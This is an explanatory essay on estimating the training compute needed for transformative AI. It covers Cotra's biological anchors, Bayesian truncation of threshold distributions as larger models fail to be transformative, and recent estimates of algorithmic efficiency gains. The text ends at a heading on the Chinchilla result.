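# Updating estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI as larger models are built

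## Compute requirements as a probability distribution

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic a computer does to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The totals run to more than twenty digits, so writers put them in powers of ten (3e23 is 3 followed by 23 zeros) and compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, found that the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and it regards compute as the best predictor of how broadly capable a model will be. Some forecasters of very powerful AI therefore first estimate how much compute it would take to train, then estimate when somebody will be able to afford that much.

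The AI in these forecasts is usually called transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind while an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she said that TAI would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

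Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which makes it hard to forecast because the definition doesn't specify what the system looks like. Cotra therefore used a stand-in, a single trained model that would have those effects if it were copied and put to work everywhere. She accepted that this could make her forecast too late or too early. Specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could, or developers might be able to afford the computation but lack the data and training environments.

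The compute threshold is the amount of training compute at which TAI becomes possible with the algorithms of a stated year. The definition specifies a year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Cotra uses 2020 and allows researchers two to five years to work on the design. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, so a forecaster can instead estimate the probability that it falls in a given range, such as below 1e30 FLOP or between 1e30 and 1e35. A full set of these probabilities is a threshold distribution.

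Cotra's distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. This width reflects ignorance, but it also follows from the arithmetic, because the compute requirement is a product of several quantities: how much computation the model does per second, how many examples it needs, and how long each example lasts. A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of a hundred on each of these three quantities can be wrong by a factor of a million on the product. For the same reason, the distribution uses a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1e30 to 1e31 is as wide as the step from 1e35 to 1e36.

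Cotra also disliked how opinion about AI had, in her account to Filan, split into two clusters. People in one cluster thought that a computer as powerful as the brain was already cheap, so human-level AI might arrive any day. People in the other thought that deep learning could never produce human-level AI, which they put perhaps seventy years away. Cotra thought that people who knew so little should also give some probability to the dates in between.

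### The biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) builds the distribution from six hypotheses, which it calls anchors. Each starts from a biological quantity and adjusts from there.

Four of the six start from the speed at which the brain computes, which Cotra put at about 1e15 FLOP per second. Following her colleague Joe Carlsmith, she reasoned that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that each synapse fires roughly once a second, and that each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. To estimate the speed of a model of 2020 design, she subtracted about one order of magnitude because the model would not need every human ability. She then added a couple of orders because human engineering tends to be less efficient than natural selection (eyes are smaller and take fewer resources to make than cameras of similar acuity). This gives a model running at 1e16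 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. An ordinary neural network of that speed would have around 3e14 parameters, the numbers that training sets.

For the three neural network anchors she put these figures into a formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The last term is the number of data points the model needs. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of subjective time a model must process to get one useful data point.

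Cotra applies the formula to a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. Each useful data point would be about an hour of play. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 60 billion hour-long tries, or about 2e25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price for compute. Given that cost, she was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

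Much of the disagreement is about H. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty, and Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of her report for lay readers, that the report's technical reviewers found this part the most contentious. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at every word, so its horizon is around a second. But Cotra expected a transformative model to need the human ability to learn new skills quickly. Natural selection produced that ability over generations that lasted months or years, and perhaps no training process can distinguish a better learner from a slightly worse one in much less time.

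There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. Human graders can reward intermediate steps without waiting for the final outcome. A model may learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Karnofsky gives the everyday example of a model that has learned to write a good next sentence and can therefore write a whole essay one sentence at a time, without being trained to write essays.

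Cotra left the horizon length open and divided its range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale, making each an anchor. Short horizons run from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, medium ones from there to a million seconds (a week and a half), and long ones up to a billion seconds (32 years). The rest of the formula stays the same, so the choice of horizon alone raises the median from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP.

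The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon but reduces the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5e8. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes, not among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, since it would need over a million times fewer parameters than a normal network of that speed. She found the figure more plausible as a rough indication of how much of a model's training has to be long-horizon.

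The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of FLOP that don't use the formula. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, from birth to about age 32, performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised that by three orders of magnitude to 1e27, partly because models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. The evolution anchor is the total computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 1e21 creatures alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's, which performs about 1e4 FLOP per second, and multiplied by 1e16 seconds to get 1e41 FLOP.

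| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does in growing up, adjusted upward | 1e27 (1e28 after a cut for levels already affordable) | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3e33 | 10% |
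| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher still | no estimate | 10% |

The weights are judgements, and Cotra presented them that way. She worked largely from the top down, starting with a 90% probability that the computation of all evolution would be enough. Evolution was a wasteful search because its populations were far larger than necessary and its signal of fitness was noisy, and engineers had already matched some of its products with a tiny fraction of the computation. The 2019 training run of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, used less computation than she attributed to a single second of evolutionary history.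 She thought a sceptic could defensibly put 25% on "none of these" instead of 10%, but she could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

She next considered the long-horizon anchor, which she treated as a somewhat conservative default. She put an 80% probability on that much compute or less being enough, but conceded that someone else might say one in three. Most of the 80% went to hypotheses that required less compute. The medium horizon got the largest share because she thought the kinds of shortcuts just described would probably shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, and were less likely to shorten it by five or six. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because, if it were right, a company could probably have already trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had.

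Some secondary accounts differ from this table. Epoch AI's illustrated summary of the report, from May 2022, gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, the reverse of Cotra's figures.

Each anchor is a distribution spanning several orders of magnitude, so the weighted mixture has no gaps between the anchors' medians. The mixture's midpoint is near the medium-horizon anchor.

### Existing models on the same scale

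Training AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP, and Cotra treated it as the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. Epoch AI estimates 3e23 for OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020), 2e25 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 5e25 for Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023). The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), about 5e26, is among the highest published for any model. It is close to the trend, since growth of four to five times a year from Gemini Ultra would give between 4.5e26 and 6.4e26 by that month. Models released since then may well have used more.

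GPT-3's training compute was about seven and a half orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median, and Grok 4's is a little over four below it. Grok 4's is also within a factor of two of the original lifetime median. These are raw FLOP counts, but Cotra's thresholds assume 2020 algorithms. A later model gets more out of each FLOP, so its raw count understates its position on her scale.

### From a threshold to a date

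Let E(t) be the largest training run that anyone could afford in year t, measured in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by year t is then the share of the threshold distribution at or below E(t). In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's assumptions, spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these trends make E grow roughly tenfold every two and a half years until they start to level off. Each extra order of magnitude in the threshold therefore delays affordability by about two and a half years. If a forecaster moves ten percentage points of probability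 from 1e28 FLOP to 1e33, those ten points move at least a dozen years into the future.

Cotra's inputs gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Karnofsky estimated that training a model somewhat larger than the brain on tasks lasting days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra assumed that TAI would not come this century if none of the anchors held, so her probability of TAI before 2100 could not exceed 90%, however fast E grew.

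The same method of converting a compute requirement into a date works with other threshold distributions. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines projections of investment, hardware and algorithms in much the same way, but derives its compute requirement from neural scaling laws rather than biology. These laws are measured relationships between a model's performance and its size and data. Even with the same threshold distribution, a forecast date can be wrong if E grows faster than the forecaster assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and attributes the error partly to this faster growth.

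### Revising the distribution with Bayes' rule

A forecaster who holds a threshold distribution has to revise it as larger models appear, and the rule for doing so is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds. If a hypothesis has a probability of 20%, the odds on it are 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies those odds by a single number:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{evidence if it is false})}$$

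The fraction is the Bayes factor. Each of its two probabilities is a likelihood, which is the chance of seeing what happened if a given hypothesis about the threshold were true.

A forecaster might give a 20% probability to the hypothesis that the compute threshold for transformative AI is below 1e30 FLOP. A company then trains the largest model yet, and it turns out to be useful but not transformative. If a third of the probability below 1e30 was at levels this model has passed, and any model past the threshold would have proved transformative, then this result had a two-in-three chance under the hypothesis and was certain otherwise. The Bayes factor is 2/3, which moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:6 and lowers the probability from 20% to about 14%.

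Evidence can also raise the probability of a low threshold. If the model had shown an ability three times as likely under a low threshold as under a high one, the odds of a low threshold would have risen from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to 43%. The hard part is estimating the likelihoods, which forecasters can't look up. In this example, the update from the disappointing model assumes that crossing the threshold would have been obvious, so a forecaster who doubts that should update less.

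To update a whole distribution rather than two rival hypotheses, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each possible threshold by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one. A likelihood of zero eliminates a threshold. In 2020, Cotra eliminated every threshold below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and discounted those just above it, which is why the lifetime anchor has two medians in the table.

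## Ruling out thresholds that models have already passed

When the largest model yet is not transformative, the simplest update is to rule out every threshold at or below the compute used to train it. Statisticians call this truncation. It is the same as applying Bayes' rule with a likelihood of zero for those thresholds and one for all higher thresholds.

Suppose C is the training compute of the largest model so far. Truncation starts from a premise: if the threshold were below C, a model trained with C would have been transformative. The forecaster then observes that such a model exists and is not transformative. If the premise is right, the threshold must be above C, so the forecaster sets the probability of everything up to C to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they again sum to one. Let F(x) be the probability, before the test, that the threshold is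 x FLOP or less. After the test, for any x above C, that probability becomes

$$F_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{F(x) - F(C)}{1 - F(C)}$$

The numerator is the prior probability that the threshold lies between C and x, and the denominator is the prior probability that it lies above C. Dividing by the same number keeps the proportions, so if a threshold near 1e33 FLOP was twice as likely as one near 1e36 before the test, it is still twice as likely afterward. This is right only if the failure at C carries no information about which higher threshold is the true one, and forecasters disagree about whether it does.

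### A bell curve centred on 1e32 FLOP

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, centred his distribution for the threshold at about 1e32 FLOP using that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He estimated that reaching the centre would take about 2.3 more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a two-in-three chance that the threshold lies between 1e29 and 1e35 FLOP.

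A model trained with 1e25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4, is seven orders of magnitude below the centre, or 2.3 standard deviations. Only about 1% of the curve lies below that point, so ruling it out changes almost nothing. (Barnett gave his numbers after GPT-4 had appeared and had presumably ruled out that region already. The 1% is what a smooth curve leaves there.)

If developers reach 1e29 FLOP and still have no transformative model, ruling out thresholds up to that level removes about 16% of the probability, because 1e29 is one standard deviation below the centre of the distribution. The new median splits the remaining 84% in half, so it falls at the original 58th percentile, about 10^32.6 or 4e32 FLOP. The median estimate of the compute needed therefore rises about fourfold after developers have increased their training compute ten-thousandfold without success.

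The chance that the next tenfold increase will be enough is the probability in the next order of magnitude divided by all the probability that survived:

$$\frac{F(10C) - F(C)}{1 - F(C)}$$

The probability that the threshold lies within the next order of magnitude is about 1.3% after a failure at 1e25 and about 11% after a failure at 1e29. Most of that rise comes from the original distribution, which already put 9.4% of the probability between 1e29 and 1e30. The failure at 1e29 only raises that to 11%.

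Failure therefore raises the estimated requirement, and it can also raise the chance of success at the next step. The remaining distance to the median still shrinks, from seven orders of magnitude after a failure at 1e25 to 3.6 after a failure at 1e29. Compute grows by four orders of magnitude between those two points, while the median rises by only about 0.6, so a higher median does not necessarily mean that transformative AI is further away.

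The same reasoning applies to searches for lost objects. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, worked out how confident a searcher should be after searching part of an area without success, when the object may not be there at all. A searcher who starts out 99% sure that the object is present, and who searches 99% of the places without finding it, should raise the probability that it is in the last 1% from about 1% to about 50%.

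### Flatter priors

A forecaster who uses a bell curve assumes that thresholds near the centre are the most likely. A log-uniform prior instead gives the same probability to every order of magnitude between two limits. The argument for it is that someone who knows only that the threshold lies between 1e24 and 1e40 FLOP has no reason to prefer one factor of ten to another. One objection is that the upper limit usually comes from the compute needed for a very wasteful method, such as simulating evolution, and that amount may have little to do with how well a neural network trained with 1e29 FLOP performs.

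With those two limits the median is 1e32, the same as Barnett's, which makes the two priors easy to compare.

| Largest model without TAI (FLOP) | Bell curve: removed | Bell curve: new median | Bell curve: chance at next tenfold | Log-uniform: removed | Log-uniform: new median | Log-uniform: chance at next tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | 1% | 10^32.0 | 1.3% | 6% | 10^32.5 | 6.7% |
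| 1e27 | 5% | 10^32.2 | 4.6% | 19% | 10^33.5 | 7.7% |
| 1e29 | 16% | 10^32.6 | 11% | 31% | 10^34.5 | 9.1% |
| 1e31 | 37% | 10^33.4 | 21% | 44% | 10^35.5 | 11% |

Under the log-uniform prior, each order of magnitude that models pass without success raises the median by half an order of magnitude. The chance of success in the next order of magnitude is one divided by the number left before the prior's upper limit, so it starts higher than under the bell curve and rises slowly. It rises only because the prior has an upper limit. Moving that limit from 1e40 to 1e50 lowers the chance after a failure at 1e29 from one in eleven to one in twenty-one.

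The figures also assume that the threshold is certain to be in the range. If we reserve a 10% probability for higher thresholds, as Cotra does, Fanshawe's formula shows that a failure at 1e29 lowers the probability that the threshold is in the range from 90% to 86%. The chance that the next tenfold increase reaches the threshold is then 7.8% instead of 9.1%.

Under some ways of counting failures, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next step will succeed. Tom Davidson used one in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, his report on artificial general intelligence for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). He treated attempts to build such a system as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, one version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system as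 a trial, so a tenfold increase contains about 231 trials.

Davidson began with Laplace's rule, which treats every possible chance of success as equally likely and gives a chance of 1 in n + 2 to the trial that follows n failures. After five failed orders of magnitude, the next one has a one-in-seven chance of success, and after nine it has a one-in-eleven chance. He found severe problems with the plain rule and replaced it with a broader family, but in that family too each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial. These rules don't assume that a fixed amount of compute is required, so a failure can only be evidence that trials rarely succeed. A failure can raise the chance of success at the next order of magnitude only if the forecaster believes there is a fixed amount to reach and has some idea of where it lies, as a forecaster with a threshold distribution does.

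### Cotra's cut in 2020

Cotra set her cut at 1e23 FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar. AlphaStar itself was weak evidence about the threshold, because a program that plays StarCraft would not transform the economy however low the threshold was. Cotra reasoned instead that AlphaStar had cost around $1 million to train, and if a transformative model had been possible for that sum or a few orders of magnitude more, she would have expected some company to have already built one, or at least models with a massive economic effect. She called this an "efficient markets" argument and described the cut as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update.

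A model trained with 1e23 FLOP is direct evidence only against thresholds up to 1e23, but under this premise the absence of a transformative model also counts against any higher threshold that a company could easily have paid to reach. This evidence weakens as training gets more expensive, so Cotra treated it as conclusive below 1e23 FLOP and worthless above 1e27, with its strength falling linearly on a logarithmic scale in between. A threshold of 1e25, halfway along that scale, keeps about half of its original probability.

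In her interview with Filan, she described the same slope in dollars. She thought it very unlikely that a transformative model could cost $1 million without somebody having already trained it, and she was indifferent at $30 billion. At AlphaStar's price of about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, $30 billion buys 3e27 FLOP, so the two descriptions agree to within a factor of three.

Her second reason for doubting very low thresholds was that they would mean the yearly economic value of machine learning could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions in a very short time, and world growth could go from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through the rates in between. Technologies do not usually develop like that. She argued that AI should already have been worth a lot more if the threshold were so close, though she did not claim that markets are always efficient or progress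 always continuous.

People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that Cotra had too much faith in markets. They felt that she was ruling out their view in advance, and she conceded to Filan that she more or less was, though not absolutely. Their objection has some force, because an investor has to believe that a training run will work before paying for it. If hardly anyone in 2020 believed that a billion dollars would buy a transformative model, the absence of such a model is weak evidence that the money would not have been enough. Filan suggested that developers might also have held back because they thought the result could destroy humanity, but Cotra did not expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic.

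The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of every other anchor's. Cotra gave the first two anchors only a quarter of the total weight between them, so the overall distribution changed little. Her charts don't show the lost probability because the plotting software rescaled each curve to a total of 100%, which made the lifetime curve taller after the cut. She had to account for the loss separately when she weighted the anchors.

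Cotra noted that, with better algorithms, a distribution for a later year could again include values below 1e23.

### The draft with two peaks

Before releasing the report, Cotra presented a version in which the combined distribution, before the cut, had two distinct peaks. The lower peak came from the lifetime anchor, for which she then assumed that training would take about as much computation as one human lifetime, or 1e24 FLOP. That is seven orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median, and few of her hypotheses put much probability in the gap. She later decided that a single lifetime was an unlikely version of the anchor and raised it to about a thousand lifetimes, or 1e27 FLOP. This brought it within four orders of magnitude of the short-horizon median, close enough that the curves overlapped and only a modest bump remained.

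Cotra called the factor of a thousand somewhat arbitrary, but she had reasons for choosing a large one. AlphaStar had trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience and OpenAI's Dota system on about 200. A comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts had found the human products three to five orders of magnitude worse on manufacturing cost, which she thought resembled a lifetime's computation. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, language and physical objects that a model would have to use computation to learn.

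The number of peaks in a forecaster's distribution changes what a failure implies. Take an invented distribution with 20% of its probability in a narrow peak around 1e24 FLOP (a standard deviation of one order of magnitude) and 80% in a wide one around 1e34 (a standard deviation of three). After a failure at 1e24, the next tenfold increase has about an 8% chance of success. After a failure at 1e27, the chance is about 1%, because almost all of the first peak has been ruled out and the second has barely begun. By 1e31 it is back to 11%. A forecaster with this distribution should be discouraged by failures around 1e27 and encouraged by later ones, although each update removes the ruled-out probability in the same way.

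Raising the lifetime anchor's median from 1e24 to 1e27 also reduced how much of its probability Cotra's cut removed. At 1e24, most of the probability would have been at levels that the cut deleted or heavily discounted, whereas at 1e27, half of it was above the point where the discount ended. This may use the same evidence twice. The anchor was raised partly because existing models had trained on hundreds or thousands of lifetimes without becoming transformative, and the absence of a transformative model was then used to remove part of the remaining probability.

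### A threshold just below the largest model

The assumption behind truncation is least plausible when a model has only just passed the threshold. Suppose the true threshold is 9e28 FLOP and a company trains a model with 1e29 FLOP. Truncation assumes this model is transformative, but there are several reasons it might not be.

The company may have trained the model on the wrong thing; AlphaStar is an extreme example. It may also have lacked something other than compute. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, lists researchers, experiments and a way of giving the model an enormous number of tries at the task. Even a model with the necessary abilities would take time to transform anything, because copies of it have to be put to work first. A forecaster who looks too early would wrongly conclude that the model was trained with too little compute.

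Truncation is also harder to justify if progress is smooth. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability occur mostly on narrow tasks, and that average performance over a broad range of tasks rises steadily with scale. If so, a model slightly above the threshold looks much like one slightly below it. The company's disappointing result is then nearly as likely with a threshold of 9e28 FLOP as with one of 1.1e29, yet truncation removes the first and keeps the second in full. Smooth progress does support ruling out thresholds far below the model's compute. If 1e26 FLOP had been enough, a model trained with a thousand times as much should have been more than capable enough, and that would be much harder to overlook.

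Truncating Barnett's distribution at 1e29 removes 16% of its probability, and more than two-fifths of that comes from the doubtful region between 1e28 and 1e29. If the forecaster keeps half the probability in that region, the median is 10^32.5 instead of 10^32.6, and the probability assigned to the next tenfold increase hardly changes. But there is now a 4% chance that developers already have enough compute and are missing something else, which full truncation rules out.

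Fanshawe's formula accounts for the chance of overlooking the object. If a search covers every location but has a 1% chance of missing the object, finding nothing is exactly as strong evidence of absence as finding nothing in a flawless search of 99% of the locations. Someone who began 99% sure that the object was there should think the odds are about even after either search.

Cotra's slope between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP does not help with this case, because all of it lies above AlphaStar. She assigns zero probability to thresholds below AlphaStar, which fits poorly with her own definition of the threshold, since it allows researchers two to five years to work on the design. Taken literally, that definition means a threshold of 9e22 FLOP could have been correct in 2020 with no transformative model due until somewhere between 2022 and 2025. Her argument that AI would already have been far more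 valuable partly addresses this problem, since two to five years of progress towards such a model should have been visible in the market. That makes a threshold just below 1e23 FLOP unlikely, but it does not justify giving it zero probability.

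## How far up the scale today's models stand

Before using Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to rule out any of Cotra's thresholds, a forecaster has to convert it to effective compute, which is roughly what a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model in 2020. If algorithms improve by a constant factor g every year, a model trained with C FLOP t years after the base year has

$$\text{effective compute} = C \times g^{t}$$

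Dividing every threshold by the same gain and leaving the model's figure unchanged gives the same result. Because the rate g compounds, a modest disagreement about it becomes a large one about where the model stands on the scale. The table converts 5e26 FLOP used in 2025.

| Yearly gain | Gain over five years | Effective compute (2020 FLOP) | What a failure at this level begins to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
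| 1.3x (doubling every 2.5 years) | 4x | 2e27 | The lower part of the lifetime anchor |
| 2.1x | 41x | 2e28 | A little over half of the lifetime anchor |
| 3x | 243x | 1e29 | Most of the lifetime anchor and the lower tail of the short-horizon anchor |
| 6x | 7,776x | 4e30 | Nearly half of the short-horizon anchor and the lower tails of the genome and medium-horizon anchors |
| 10x | 100,000x | 5e31 | More than half of the short-horizon anchor |

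The top row uses the rate Cotra assumed. At that rate, ruling out everything up to the 2025 level would remove at most two or three percentage points of her total probability, because she gave the lifetime anchor only 5%. At 6x a year, it would remove about 14 points, including nearly all of the lifetime anchor's five and nearly half of the short-horizon anchor's twenty.

Thresholds with different base years are comparable only after conversion to the same year. Barnett's central estimate of 1e32 FLOP assumed 2023 algorithms. In 2020 terms, it is about 3e33 FLOP if algorithms improved 3x a year and 2e34 if they improved 6x, which puts it near Cotra's genome and medium-horizon anchors rather than her short-horizon one.

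### The rate Cotra assumed

Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. In a passage of her report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she explains that they retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra also cited software for solving optimisation problems, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for two decades, and a 2013 survey of six fields with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

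She then assumed slower progress than most of this evidence showed. No transformative model existed yet, so researchers could not work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, the way large groups could work on a narrow benchmark such as image classification. Halving that compute might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that some readers would want to adjust the rate up instead of down.

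Most of the gap between Cotra's rate and later ones comes from the evidence she started with, and only a small part comes from her caution. At Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate, 5e26 FLOP in 2025 converts to 7e27, a little over three times what Cotra's rate gives. At 3x a year it converts to 1e29, 18 times higher again. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings.

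### Estimates since 2024

Nobody can afford to rebuild the largest models with older methods, so most later estimates use records of released models. For each model, researchers need its training compute, release date and some measure of its ability.

One way to estimate how fast compute requirements fall is to choose a level of ability and compare the models that reached it with successively less compute. The results are noisy because few models qualify. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

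Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, is the source of the widely used figure of 3x a year. It implies a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 64x a year. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting bias could go in either direction and true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

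Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for 179 models, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then separated compute from everything else with the equation

$$\text{ability} = k \ln F + b$$

Here F is training compute, k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family differ in size but share a training recipe. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 points of ability. Better algorithms and data added 0.30 points a year at the frontier, about as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

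The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. The three Llama families give yearly gains of 4x, 5x and 20x, and the plausible range across all three is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues distrust the 20x result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* averages the trends at several ability levels, using subjective weights, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing model halves every two months. One commenter on the forum LessWrong called this an overestimate but agreed that 3× per year was too low for catching up to existing models.

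Catching up also differs from reaching a new level of ability. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The developer of the first transformative model will have no such model to distill, so catch-up rates overstate how much the compute needed for that first model has fallen.

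Most of these estimates also leave out much of post-training, the further training that turns a general language model into a useful assistant or a better reasoner. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training adds another 3x a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies that figure by growth in pre-training and concludes that the best models improve as if physical compute were growing more than 30x a year. Epoch AI notes, however, that Anthropic gave no reasoning for its estimate. Ho's own best guess in that article, including post-training, is 10x a year from algorithms and data, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

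These figures mostly describe recent years, but the conversion needs an average since 2020, Cotra's base year. The comparison that fits best starts from GPT-3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2x to 5x a year. Over five years, that puts 5e26 FLOP between 2e28 and 2e30 on Cotra's scale. The estimate uses only one pair of models and one benchmark, and developers have become better at training for benchmarks, which would inflate the result.

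Some writers doubt that algorithmic efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, argues that many improvements are adjustments to a particular combination of hardware and model size, that each has a ceiling, and that engineers have to start again when the setup changes. Ho has a related doubt about his own guess of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to account for that. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data.

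Algorithmic progress of 2x to 6x a year since 2020 seems easier to defend than Cotra's 1.3x or anything above 10x. At those rates, matching a 2025 model trained with 5e26 FLOP would take between 2e28 and 4e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That range runs from the middle of the lifetime anchor to just below the middle of the short-horizon anchor.

### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small language models. They removed recent innovations one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Multiplying the separate savings gave an expected total of about 22x over an older design, but the combined innovations saved only 7.9x.

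Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, a kind of network common in language models before 2017, with the newer transformer, which GPT models use, across a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3x at 1e15 FLOP to 26x at 3e16. Extending the trend to the 1.3e22 FLOP typical of notable models in 2023 gives 352x. They multiply this by 3.7 for a better balance between model size and data and by 2.6 for everything else they counted, which gives about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year.

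On a logarithmic scale, this explains most of the earlier estimate of 22,000x, but it depends on extrapolating the trend across five orders of magnitude, because none of the LSTM runs reached 1e17 FLOP.

If they are right, much of the measured progress can't be used to convert to Cotra's scale, because her 2020 base year already includes the transformer, which dates from 2017. The remaining factors multiply to only about 10x by 2023, and some of that also predates 2020. This figure excludes better data and reasoning, so it is probably too low for the models of 2025, but it shows how misleading a rate measured from 2012 can be. Gundlach and colleagues give a starker example of how much the baseline matters, using a series of growing transformers that activate only part of the network for each word. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over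 ordinary transformers stays at 2x.

An algorithm that saves more compute in larger training runs would reduce a requirement of 1e34 FLOP by a larger factor than the one measured at 1e22 FLOP. Developers only get those savings if they keep building larger models, so slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, but Cotra's forecast treats the two as independent.

### The Chinchilla result

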